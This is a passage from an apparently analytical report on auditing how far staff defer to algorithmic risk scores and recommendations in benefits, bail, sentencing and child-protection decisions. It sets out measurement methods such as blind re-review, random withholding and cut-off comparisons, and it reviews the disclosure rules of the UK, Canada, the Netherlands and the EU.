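The law's vague wording excuses some omissions better than others. The law names employment and health care but not unemployment benefits. Those benefits can still count, because the list of areas only gives examples, and in 2026 the employment department wrote in its own category. But someone filling in the form in 2024 could honestly have thought that unemployment benefits didn't count. The prison department's omission is harder to excuse because the law expressly mentions both scores and criminal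 justice.

Agencies also have a practical reason to answer "no", because only those that answer "yes" have to describe each system's purpose, alternatives, data and safeguards, and then take part in an interview. Copeland and Glaberson add that agencies face no consequences for answering wrongly.

The employment department had read a reporting duty narrowly before. During the pandemic, lawmakers required it to report how many workers it had found ineligible for benefits. It reported about 705,000 denied or disqualified claims, but had disqualified 3.4 million for procedural reasons alone, such as missing documents. The department told the Legislative Analyst's Office that it had understood "found ineligible" to exclude those cases. This earlier reading makes it more plausible that the department also read AB 302 narrowly, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive lawmakers either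 time. The spreadsheet that Copeland and Glaberson obtained doesn't show how the department read AB 302, because it contains no reasoning from any agency.

The two researchers conclude that regulating these systems through transparency will fail and that it makes their use seem normal. They are right that an agency's unchecked "no" is weak evidence. But the 2026 list did reveal useful facts, such as that prison staff have no way to correct an automated risk score, and California hasn't yet tried checking the agencies that report no systems.

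The technology department could start by interviewing a random sample of 30 of the 165 agencies that reported no high-risk system. If 16 of the 165 were actually using one, the sample would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of those 16. An interview would find the system only if the people interviewed knew about it, so the department should also ask for each agency's software contracts and any written rules that mention a score.

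## How to measure what role a system plays

Staff who follow 95 percent of a system's recommendations may be deferring to it or reaching the same conclusions on their own. To find out which, an auditor needs cases in which staff decided without seeing the recommendation.

### Override rates and review times

The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff reject or change. An organization can usually calculate it from logs it already keeps, but an overall rate can mislead.

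An auditor should count overrides separately in each direction, because the overall rate can hide a large difference between the two. Suppose the software in a benefits office recommends denying 2,000 of the year's 10,000 applications and approving the other 8,000. Staff reject 100 of the recommended denials and 1,600 of the recommended approvals. The overall override rate of 17 percent makes the staff look independent, but they rejected 20 percent of the recommended approvals and only 5 percent of the recommended denials, so most of their overrides were denials. ICE officers also overrode release recommendations far more often than detention recommendations.

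Review time is the time between opening a file and signing the decision. Long times are weak evidence that the caseworker made the decision, because they may have left the file open over lunch, or spent half an hour on it and still deferred to the software. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can read a 40-page file in 20 seconds, but some applications are simple enough to decide quickly.

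### Influence

Influence is the difference that seeing the recommendation makes to the decision:

Influence = P(adverse decision | recommendation shown) − P(adverse decision | same cases, recommendation hidden)

P is probability, and an adverse decision is a denial, a detention or any other outcome against the person. The "same cases" condition is hard to meet because the office normally decides each case only once, after seeing the recommendation.

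In the benefits office, staff denied 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants whom the software recommended denying, or 95 percent. An auditor picks 200 of those 2,000 files at random, removes the recommendations and gives the files to caseworkers who have not seen them before. The caseworkers deny 110, or 55 percent. The difference, 40 percentage points, is the influence of the recommendation. Across all 2,000 cases, that means about 800 of the 1,900 denials depended on it. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the number is somewhere between 660 and 940.

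Another office has the same caseload and the same 5 percent override rate for denials. When its caseworkers review 200 files without the recommendation, they deny 186, or 93 percent, compared with 95 percent when they see it. The recommendation's influence there is 2 points, or about 40 denials. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the true influence could be zero, but it is far below 40 points.

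Influence is a net figure, because a recommendation to deny can occasionally push a skeptical caseworker toward approval, and each such case cancels out one in which the recommendation led to a denial. This makes little difference in the office with 40 points of influence. Staff there approved only 100 of the 2,000 applicants, so at most 100 people could have been approved because of the recommendation, and between 800 and 900 were denied because of it. In the office with 2 points, the recommendation could have led to up to 140 denials and up to 100 approvals.

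Measuring influence also doesn't show whether the decisions were wrong. The 800 denials may have been correct if the software pointed to evidence that caseworkers would otherwise have missed, as UnitedHealthcare's authorization model did, according to the company's minutes. Someone would have to check the files against the rules to find out.

### Blind re-review

The auditor in this example used blind re-review, in which staff decide old cases again without seeing the recommendation. The method requires each file as it stood on the day of the original decision, the recommendation, the outcome, and reviewers who do the same job as the original decision-makers. An organization can use it on past years, and nobody's benefits depend on the result while the audit is running.

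The test fails if reviewers can guess the recommendation. They will soon notice if the software recommended denying every file in the batch, so the auditor should mix in plenty of files it recommended approving. A note in the file such as "high score, see risk report" would also reveal the recommendation. If new evidence has been added to a file since the original decision, reviewers are no longer judging the same case.

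Reviewers may also work more carefully because they know someone is checking them, or because they have more time than usual. The auditor can measure this by giving them another 200 cases that the system recommended denying, this time with the recommendation visible. If they deny 80 percent instead of the usual 95, the conditions of the audit explain 15 points of the 40-point drop and the recommendation explains the other 25.

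Caseworkers' experience with the software is harder to correct for. Those who have seen its recommendations for years may have learned to decide as it does, even when the recommendation is hidden. Their blind decisions would then make the software's influence look smaller than it is.

### Random withholding

An organization can also hide the software's recommendation from staff in a random selection of new cases. The software still calculates and records a recommendation for every case, so an analyst can later compare cases where staff saw a particular recommendation with cases where the same recommendation was hidden. Because the selection is random, other differences between the two groups tend to even out.

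*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk from their age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the assessment in randomly selected cases.

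*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same tool in four Utah counties, with 9,855 people at their first arrest in the study period. Utah judges made this decision from paper files, without a hearing. The table shows how often judges required cash bail, calculated from the published results of both trials.

| Trial and recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | Difference |
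|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, cash bail recommended | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) | +8 points |
| Dane County, release recommended | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) | −3 points |
| Utah, release recommended | About 80% | About 72% | −8 points |
| Utah, release not recommended | About 85% | About 84% | −1 point |

In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation about 70 percent of the time when the judge could not see it, and about 76 percent of the time when the judge could. Most of that agreement would have existed without the tool, so treating the full 76 percent as deference would overstate the tool's influence.

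The tool probably still had an effect when it recommended cash bail, but the 8-point increase has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the effect could be very small. The 3-point decrease could be chance, and the trial covered only one judge. The two changes almost cancel out in the total. The judge required cash bail in 25.2 percent of all cases with the recommendation hidden and 25.6 percent with it shown, so an analyst who compared only the totals would have found no effect.

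The Utah results show that a high override rate doesn't rule out influence. Judges who saw a recommendation to release someone still required cash bail about 72 percent of the time, but they would have required it about 80 percent of the time without the recommendation. The margin of error on that 8-point difference is only about 2 points because the trial was much larger.

Detecting a small effect takes many cases. For the office where the software has 2 points of influence, a reliable test would need about 2,200 recommended denials with the recommendation shown and another 2,200 with it hidden, which is more than two years' worth. An organization that wants to show its software has little influence can more realistically show that the influence is below some limit, such as 6 points.

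### How habit distorts a trial

Random withholding assumes that staff decide the cases without a recommendation as they would if the tool didn't exist. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain why that can be wrong. They distinguish the effects of seeing a recommendation for the first time, getting used to the tool, and losing it after long use. They define these effects by the outcomes for the people being decided about, but the same reasoning applies to the decisions themselves.

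Suppose caseworkers who have never used the software deny 55 percent of a certain kind of application. They deny 70 percent on the first day they see its recommendations, and 95 percent after a year. The full effect is 40 percentage points, of which 15 appeared immediately and 25 developed with habit. If the office now runs a trial that hides the recommendation in some cases, the same caseworkers might deny 75 percent of those applications, because they have picked up the software's pattern. The trial would compare 95 percent with 75 percent and find an effect of 20 points, half the full effect.

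Staff who see too many poor alerts start to ignore them, so a trial in the first month could overstate the tool's long-term influence.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial looked for effects of one case on the next and found none, although that test may have been too weak to detect them. They propose randomizing staff instead of cases, so that some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. This design needs many more decision-makers than most offices have, and it would have been impossible in the Dane County trial, which had only one judge.

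An organization may object that withholding a good tool is unfair to the people whose cases go without it. The objection is reasonable once there is evidence that the tool helps. Before then, nobody knows which group is better off, and staff still decide every case with all the other information they normally have.

### Jumps at a cut-off

Outsiders usually can't make an organization hide its recommendations, but they may be able to use a cut-off in the score. If software recommends denial for every score above 70, people who score 70 and 71 are nearly alike, yet they get opposite recommendations. An analyst can compare what happens to them:

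Jump = P(adverse decision | score just above the cut-off) − P(adverse decision | score just below it)

The analyst fits a trend to the decisions on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the two trends at that point. The trends account for the fact that denials would normally rise a little with every point of score. If staff deny 50 percent of people who score 70 and 82 percent of people who score 71, and denials elsewhere rise by about 2 percentage points with each point of score, the jump is about 30 percentage points.

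The method needs the exact score, the cut-off and the decision in many cases, but no experiment. It measures the effect of a recommendation to deny compared with a recommendation to approve. This differs slightly from influence, which is the effect of a recommendation compared with none. The result also applies only to people near the cut-off, and not to someone who scores 95.

Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those below a cut-off. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and that their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. These differences show that judges paid attention to the recommendation, but they followed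 it less than half the time when it favored an alternative to incarceration.

A jump at a cutoff score is misleading if something else changes at the same score. It can also mislead if staff can adjust an answer to move someone across the cutoff, because the people on either side are then no longer alike. Kentucky's bail system had the first problem. Its risk score ran from 0 to 24, and according to the Minneapolis Fed, 6 to 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 or more as high risk. From June 2011, the state also recommended that judges not set money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Someone with 13 points therefore differed from someone with 14 in both the risk label and the recommendation.

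Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two by using the period before June 2011, when judges could see the labels but there were no recommendations:

Effect of the recommendation = jump after the change − jump before the change

For example, if lenient bail had been 10 percentage points more common just below the cut-off before the change and 25 points more common afterward, the recommendation would account for 15 points. The new policy complicated this comparison by also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases and adjusted for the rest. On that basis, the recommendations made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common among people near the cut-off.

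Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges can easily see without software that such people are low risk, but the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame if someone they release is arrested again. If that is right, teaching staff to interpret scores better would not remove the influence, because the influence doesn't come from the information in the score.

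### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest method is to compare decisions from before and after an organization introduces a tool. It needs only routine statistics, so journalists and campaigners often rely on it. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because other changes can affect the figures, as they could have with Canada's refusal rates after the country introduced Chinook.

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011, and the measured effect depends on what is counted and when. In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations. Both figures can be right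 because some people had already been paying bail and getting out, so judges could drop the bail requirement without changing who was released. Timing matters too, because judges adjusted to the tool and then drifted back toward their earlier habits, according to research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A comparison group makes the method stronger. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the risk assessment with defendants who weren't, before and after the courts adopted it. If sentences had become shorter for everyone, the change would have appeared in both groups and they could have subtracted it. They found no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, because judges had become more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high ones, and the changes balanced out. The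 jump at the cut-off shows that the tool did play a role, even though the net effect alone would suggest otherwise.

Many studies of this kind are weak. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes an analysis that pooled 22 observational studies and linked risk tools to less incarceration. The analysts rated more than half of those studies at serious risk of bias.

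### Planted errors

An auditor can also insert recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the staff correct. This tests most organizations' claim that human review catches the software's mistakes. The auditor needs cases with an agreed right answer and has to intercept the decisions before they affect anyone.

The number of planted errors that staff correct means little unless other staff decide the same cases without a recommendation. Suppose an auditor plants 40 wrong recommendations to deny, and staff correct 12. If other caseworkers decide 34 of the same 40 files correctly without a recommendation, the wrong recommendations probably account for 22 of the 28 uncorrected errors. If those caseworkers also got only 12 right, the software would have made no difference, and the problem would be the staff's training or the difficulty of the files.

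The errors must be realistic. If one is obvious, such as a recommendation to deny a 90-year-old a pension for being too young, staff will notice it and then watch for others. Correcting an error should also take as much work as it does on an ordinary day, because *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that extra effort discourages corrections. If the real system requires a written justification, a test with a "fix" button would overstate how many errors staff catch.

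Experiments with biased recommendations use the same idea. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among equally qualified job applicants with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favored applicants of a particular race. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one (University of Washington, 2025). With a biased AI, they picked the applicants it favored up to 90 percent of the time (as summarized in *BiasLab*, 2026). Real employers may choose differently, since they have to work with the people they pick.

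Professionals were harder to sway in an experiment that European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs applying for a job or a loan. Participants did this with no AI, with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with an AI that considered them and favored men and Germans. They earned more if the applicants they picked did well.

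The professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Yet their frequent disagreement with the AI did not keep its bias out of their decisions. Without AI, they slightly favored women, but with the biased AI they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

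Planting errors in a live system is risky, because a decision based on one can take effect before anyone intercepts it. Using accidental errors is sometimes safer. Albright describes a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Sentences tended to follow the mistake, although the facts of the case had not changed. Any organization that has corrected a software fault could examine in the same way the decisions its staff made while the fault was active.

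### Evidence of independent judgment

Several of these studies found people exercising real judgment. Virginia's risk score rated young defendants as more likely to reoffend, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the recommendations fully, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims the score didn't reflect.

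The clearest case is the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills. The risk score summarized a family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the teams of social workers heard in full. The teams therefore had good reasons to disagree with the score, and managers had trained them not to decide from it alone.

Because the score did not lead teams to investigate high-scoring children more often, the influence formula gives a result close to zero. But the tool changed which children they investigated. Investigators found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited when teams had no score, and on about 11 percent when teams had it. Hospital visits for injury also fell. An auditor who looked only at how often teams acted on a high score would have missed these effects.

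Disparities in harm were also 50 to 80 percent smaller when teams had the score. Without it, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families each had more harm recorded in hospital data than other children. None of the four reductions is statistically significant alone, but together they are very unlikely to be chance. Teams without the score also investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores, and this difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. That result is less certain because the trial included only 170 Black children.

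Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. Teams using the score did at least as well as the algorithm alone at preventing harm, though that estimate is imprecise, and they produced smaller disparities. This supports the claim that people added something the algorithm lacked.

But staff can exercise independent judgment and still decide badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining judges seem to have used extra information well. According to *Man and machine*, they were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though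 such an address predicts little. A high override rate can therefore be evidence that staff are free to disagree with a system, but it can't show that their disagreement helps.

*Man and machine* concludes that the research on judges does not suggest they over-rely on risk tools, which have had at most a very modest effect. That is a fair reading of the court studies, mostly from the United States, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every office that uses a score. Judges don't answer to supervisors as ICE officers do, and the social workers in the child protection trial also faced no consequences for ignoring the score. An insurer's care coordinators may be in a very different position, so their employer would need to measure the score's influence in its own offices.

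### Random checks for triage tools

Triage tools need a different test, a check of randomly chosen unflagged cases, because staff may never see those cases otherwise. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 benefit claims, and investigators find fraud in 200 of the flagged claims. If the agency then checks 300 of the other 9,000 at random and finds fraud in six, or 2 percent, there are probably about 180 fraudulent claims among the 9,000. With so few cases found, the true number could be from about 80 to 390.

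This result shows what the tool misses, but not how much the tool determines who gets investigated. To measure that, the agency can take a random 1,000 claims, remove the flags, and ask investigators to choose 100 to examine. If the software had also flagged 100 of the 1,000, and only 30 names are on both lists, then 70 of the 100 flagged people would have avoided an investigation if staff had chosen. The tool therefore raises a flagged person's chance of being investigated by 70 percentage points, even if investigators later judge every case perfectly.

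A flag may also affect what investigators find. The agency can test this by putting flagged claims and randomly chosen ones in the same queue, and showing the flag on only half of the flagged claims. If investigators report fraud in 20 percent of the claims with a visible flag and 14 percent of those with a hidden one, showing the flag added 6 percentage points. A senior investigator who doesn't know which claims had a visible flag could then review the findings to check whether the extra cases are real fraud.

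Random checks put honest people through an investigation for no reason specific to them, so the agency should use the least intrusive check that works and shouldn't stop anyone's payments in the meantime. Random checks also need large samples to find rare problems. If only one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random check of 300 claims will usually find no fraud.

Sometimes outside records can replace the checks. Grimon and Mills could not send investigators to the families that the teams had decided not to visit, so they linked the children to statewide hospital records, where doctors who took no part in the decision had recorded injuries. Among the children whom teams chose not to investigate, those in the group with the score later suffered somewhat less harm, although the difference is only borderline significant. A benefits agency has no such records of undetected fraud, but it may be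 able to use appeal rulings or later income records to see whether it wrongly stopped someone's payments.

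## What organizations would have to disclose for the role to be checked

If a benefits office announced that "caseworkers make every decision", nobody outside the office could test the claim, because a caseworker signs every decision, whether or not they read the file. The office could instead disclose that its software recommended 2,000 denials last year and that caseworkers approved 100 of those applicants. It could also state that it keeps the logs for five years, and that the state auditor may pick any 200 files and have other caseworkers decide them without seeing the software's recommendation. The auditor could then find out whether the office was exaggerating its caseworkers' independence.

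A description is verifiable if the organization links each claim in it to a record that could show the claim to be false, and to someone entitled to inspect that record. A certificate that staff took a course on overriding the software does not meet this test, because staff could hold the same certificate in an office where nobody overrides it. Nor does a complete log that only the organization may open. The right to inspect is also not enough if the record doesn't exist. Canada's Chinook, for example, keeps no copy of what an officer saw on the screen, so even an auditor with full access could not reconstruct it.

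The inspector also has to choose the files. An office that selects its own 200 can select the ones with the longest notes.

### What governments ask for now

UK central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool they use that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for people writing these records, lists six fields on the decision-making process, in which the department describes how the tool fits into the process, what it shows staff, how people review its output, how often they use it, what training they get and how someone can appeal. The guidance suggests about 150 words for all six, and the department has to give a number only in the field on frequency and scale.

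The guidance includes an invented example, a council's tool for allocating places at secondary schools. In one field, the tool "makes a recommendation", which the admissions team checks before families hear the result. In another, "the automated process makes approx. 3000 decisions" a year. The council counts how many allocations its staff override and how many appeals succeed, but it gives neither figure. Without the override figure, a reader can't tell whether staff changed three of the 3,000 allocations, which would make "decisions" the better word, or 600, which would make "recommendations" better. Departments will presumably imitate the example.

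Canada's rules are harder to avoid by calling a system decision support, because they apply even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about each system. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department chooses between full and partial automation, describes the system's role in its own words, and selects a range for the share of clients the system covers, such as 26 to 50 percent. "Partial automation" would cover both a tool whose advice officers reject half the time and one whose advice they have never rejected.

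Other questions in the assessment are more useful to an auditor. Departments must answer yes or no to whether their records capture every recommendation, identify the version of the system behind each decision, and log overrides. An auditor can ask to see the log behind a "yes", but the department doesn't have to publish how many overrides the log contains.

Canadian government departments complete an algorithmic impact assessment when they design a system and again before it goes live. No officer has used the system on a real case by then, so any answer about its role is a forecast. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, but the standard questions still don't cover how often officers override the system.

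The scoring creates a further problem. The answers produce a risk score out of 169, which determines the safeguards a system needs. Departments that earn at least 80 percent of the points for precautions have their risk score cut by 15 percent. This reduction can take a system from 90 points (53 percent, high impact) to 76.5 points (45 percent, moderate impact). Promising to log overrides helps earn the reduction, and departments should have evidence ready but have to produce it only on request. The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, which on a question about risk is the option for the lowest risk.

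Some departments volunteer more than a "yes". One completed assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, describes agents manually checking a random selection of benefit claims for which no change in benefits is expected. These checks can find people the software wrongly passed over. With the number of checks and the number of errors found, a reader could estimate how often the software makes this mistake.

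The Netherlands has a national algorithm register. The Dutch interior ministry's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), a consultation version, provides a free-text field on human intervention, where organizations can use up to 2,500 characters to explain how people use, check and adjust the results. No law requires them to fill it in, but if they don't, the website shows readers that it is empty. In the ministry's example, about traffic lights, an employee could adjust the lights by hand if the algorithm made mistakes. The example doesn't include how often employees do this.

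The Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government, concluded in its *Whitepaper 5 sterren model* (2024) that entries in the Dutch register were often of limited value and gave readers too little insight into how algorithms work and affect people. It proposed a five-star scale for transparency instead.

The EU's AI Act puts more weight on records. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 86, a person who believes a decision based on a listed high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or rights can, in most cases, request "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". This is close to asking for the system's functional role, but the deployer still writes the answer. The logs may not be enough to check that answer, because they may show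 what the software produced but not what the caseworker did next.

The Act also requires suppliers to register listed systems that they have judged not to be high-risk. The Digital Omnibus kept this duty but simplified the information required, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Suppliers must still document their assessments. An outsider can learn from the register that a system exists, but needs the assessment to test the supplier's reasoning. Nobody yet knows how well the duties for listed high-risk uses work, because they don't start until December 2027.

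| Instrument | What the organization describes in words | What it must count or record |
|---|---|---|
| UK transparency record | The tool's place in the process, human review, appeals | Frequency and scale of use |
| Canadian impact assessment | The system's role and output | Share of clients covered, in bands; whether it logs overrides |
| Dutch register | How people use, check and adjust results | Nothing about use except start and end dates |
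| EU AI Act | The system's role, if an affected person asks | Automatic logs, which the deployer keeps |

None of the four requires an organization to publish how often staff reject a recommendation, let alone what they decide without one.

### Matching each claim to evidence

Regulators have already proposed most of the necessary records. In its May 2026 checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS suggests tracking how often staff override a system, measuring their reaction times, testing their decisions without the system, and planting errors to see whether they notice. It also suggests auditing a fixed share of the logs, such as 10 percent, and using independent auditors. But institutions use the checklist to assess themselves, and one can fail every item without the public knowing.

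The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, recommends logging overrides and the reasons for each. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuously assessing whether human control is effective, because a legal requirement to have a human overseer is little evidence of how well that person can do the job.

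The table below combines these proposals with the tests in the previous section. It is a synthesis, and no government requires all of it.

| Claim | Records to keep | Evidence against the claim | Who should inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff decide" | Overrides in each direction, review times, results of blind re-review | Staff decide very differently when they can't see the recommendation | An outside auditor who picks the files |
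| "It's only a database" | List of output fields, actions that happen automatically, limits on what staff can change | A score or label for each person, or a payment that stops before anyone looks | Anyone, for the list of fields; an auditor, for the live system |
| "It only prioritizes" | Share of adverse outcomes that began with a flag, random checks of unflagged cases | Nearly all adverse outcomes began with a flag, though unflagged cases have similar problems | An auditor with access to both kinds of case |
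| "The customer decides" | Default settings, share of customers who changed them, how often customers accept people the software would refuse | Most customers keep the defaults and refuse almost everyone the software would refuse | A regulator that can question both supplier and customers |
| "It's not high-risk" | Published reasons for each part of the legal test | The reasons rely on words that aren't in the law, or don't match how staff use the output | A central office that also checks a random sample of "no" answers |

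These records can be misread if someone looks at only one of them. The agency in the previous section flagged 1,000 of 10,000 claims and found fraud in 200. The random check suggested about 180 more fraudulent claims among the unflagged ones, so the flagged group contained only about half the fraud. If the agency investigated only flagged claims, every investigation and all 200 findings began with a flag, and someone who saw only that record could overestimate the software's accuracy.

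A supplier would also have to disclose its default settings and the acceptance rate together. Suppose 500 landlords use a screening product and 450 have never changed its cut-off. If those 450 refuse 97 percent of applicants below it, the supplier's default largely determines the outcome. If they read those applicants' files and accept 40 percent of them, the landlords are making real decisions even though they never changed the setting.

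An organization needs to produce only those of the five sets of records that are relevant to what it claims. For example, a deployer that openly says its software determines eligibility has no reason to run a blind re-review, and can spend the money on testing whether the software is right.

### Logs, changes and conflicting accounts

A useful log has one line for each case, with the recommendation, the software version, the time someone opened the file, the decision and its time, and any reason for departing from the recommendation. It should also note whether anything happened to the person concerned before staff acted. California's employment department could have had a person review every flagged claim but frozen the payments before the review, and a reader could tell only by comparing the times.

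Six months is too short to keep such a log. Patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, and the court ordered it to hand over some records going back to 2017. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months would have almost nothing to produce in such a case. Keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk, because they describe people's benefits, health or criminal records. An organization can reduce that risk by replacing names with case numbers and storing the key that links them separately.

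Organizations should also have to announce changes to thresholds, available recommendations and what staff are allowed to do. Canada requires an assessment to be updated when a system's functionality or scope changes. That rule would probably have covered ICE's removal of the "release" recommendation. It might not have covered the Australian health department's decision that assessors must accept the aged care tool's result, because the department could have made that change without altering the algorithm. Such a change may matter more to the people being assessed than a new version of the software.

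The last addition is a duty to reconcile what the organization tells different audiences. CoreLogic advertised CrimSAFE as delivering a leasing decision and later argued in court that the landlords decided. The Home Office accepted in an internal assessment that IPIC involved profiling but told the regulator that it used none. In both cases, outsiders noticed only after litigation or years of information requests. Under this duty, an organization would keep one dated file of what it has told the public, regulators, courts and buyers about a system's role, and a named official would have to explain any differences.

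Some differences between descriptions would have good explanations. Laws define "automated decision" differently, and an old advertisement may exaggerate. Organizations should therefore have to explain the differences, not use the same words everywhere. Lawyers will probably respond by making every description equally vague, so this duty would achieve little without the logs.

### A sample entry

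California's inventory has enough information to fill in part of an entry for the California Static Risk Assessment, the prison score from 1 to 5. Everything in the table comes from the California Department of Technology, and "missing" means the information isn't in the inventory's entry for the score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | A score of 5 excludes people from two community re-entry programs and places them under "High Control" parole supervision |
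| Output | A score that predicts the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release to parole |
| Other uses | Priority for places in education and job training |
| What staff can change | Nothing, if the software calculated the score |
| How to dispute an automated score | Appeal to the county that reported the criminal history |
| How to dispute a manual score | Appeal within the prison department |
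| People with a score of 5 in the past year | Missing |
| Appeals, corrections and time taken | Missing |
| Changes | The University of California, Irvine, has revalidated the scoring program; the number of people whose scores changed is missing |
| Records open to inspection, and to whom | Missing |

The description in the first row is longer than the state's phrase, "validated risk assessment tool", but someone in prison could act on it. It also shows that an override rate would be pointless here, since staff can't override an automated score. More useful figures would be how many people the score excludes and how quickly a county corrects a mistake. If a county takes nine months to correct a record, a man could win his appeal and still lose more than a quarter of the 32 months he might have spent in his re-entry program.

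Nothing missing from the entry seems especially sensitive. The department would be publishing totals, not anyone's criminal record or the weights in the formula.

### Gaming

Organizations that look for fraud or other violations say that disclosure would help people avoid detection. UK authorities have accepted this argument more than once. In *IC-304527-Q0F2* (2024), the ICO let the Home Office withhold parts of its documents on IPIC's rules. In a separate case, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals about information requests, dismissed an appeal over criteria held by the Home Office.

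Privacy International responds to the objection that disclosure would let people game a tool by arguing that people can game an output only if it matters. This is a good answer to the claim that the tool plays a minor role, but it doesn't address the objection, because a tool can matter a great deal and still stop working once everyone knows its rules.

A better answer is to publish different information, such as how often staff reject a tool's recommendations. Suppose the Home Office reported that caseworkers had rejected 8 percent of IPIC's recommendations to detain someone and 30 percent of its other recommendations. A migrant could not use either figure to avoid a flag. The UK's guidance for transparency records likewise advises departments to be careful with technical details and data, but notes that wider information about how a tool fits into a decision may still be safe to release.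 It also recommends publishing a record with some fields blacked out and a short explanation, rather than no record.

Publishing some totals would help people cheat. If a benefits agency published how many people it checked in each town, a fraudster could see where checks were rare. The agency should give those figures to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor's conclusion should be public.

### Trade secrets

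Most questions about the role of a supplier's software can be answered without the code, though suppliers often object that the software is confidential. In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota covered design documents and staff pay records, but not the source code. It also covered reviews by UnitedHealth's internal AI board and any savings on post-acute care that the company had projected when it bought naviHealth.

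The judge left the code out of the order because it wasn't relevant to a claim about who made the decisions, not because it was a trade secret. So the order suggests that a court can examine who decided without seeing the code, but it doesn't settle how far the law protects source code.

The code matters more when people also dispute the output. A disabled person who thinks a formula undervalues dementia needs to know the formula or have an expert test it. Under Canada's directive, when the government licenses proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside auditors, with safeguards against disclosure. An agency has to secure that right before it signs the contract, since it will have little bargaining power afterward.

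### Military secrecy

An army can't publish how it identifies targets, and even totals might help an enemy. Inspectors with security clearance and the power to demand records could instead examine a system like Lavender confidentially. They could check what the database contains and how officers used it, then publish a short finding, such as whether officers usually did more than confirm the software's output.

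Such an inspection is weaker than public disclosure because the inspectors work for the same state as the army, and outsiders would have to trust their competence and honesty. But it would be much better evidence than the present exchange between anonymous officers and a military spokesperson. The inspection also depends on the army having kept records. For civilian tools, the UK guidance recommends that a body fill in the full record even when it can publish none of it. Armies could do the same, so that a later inquiry would have records to examine.

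### Cost

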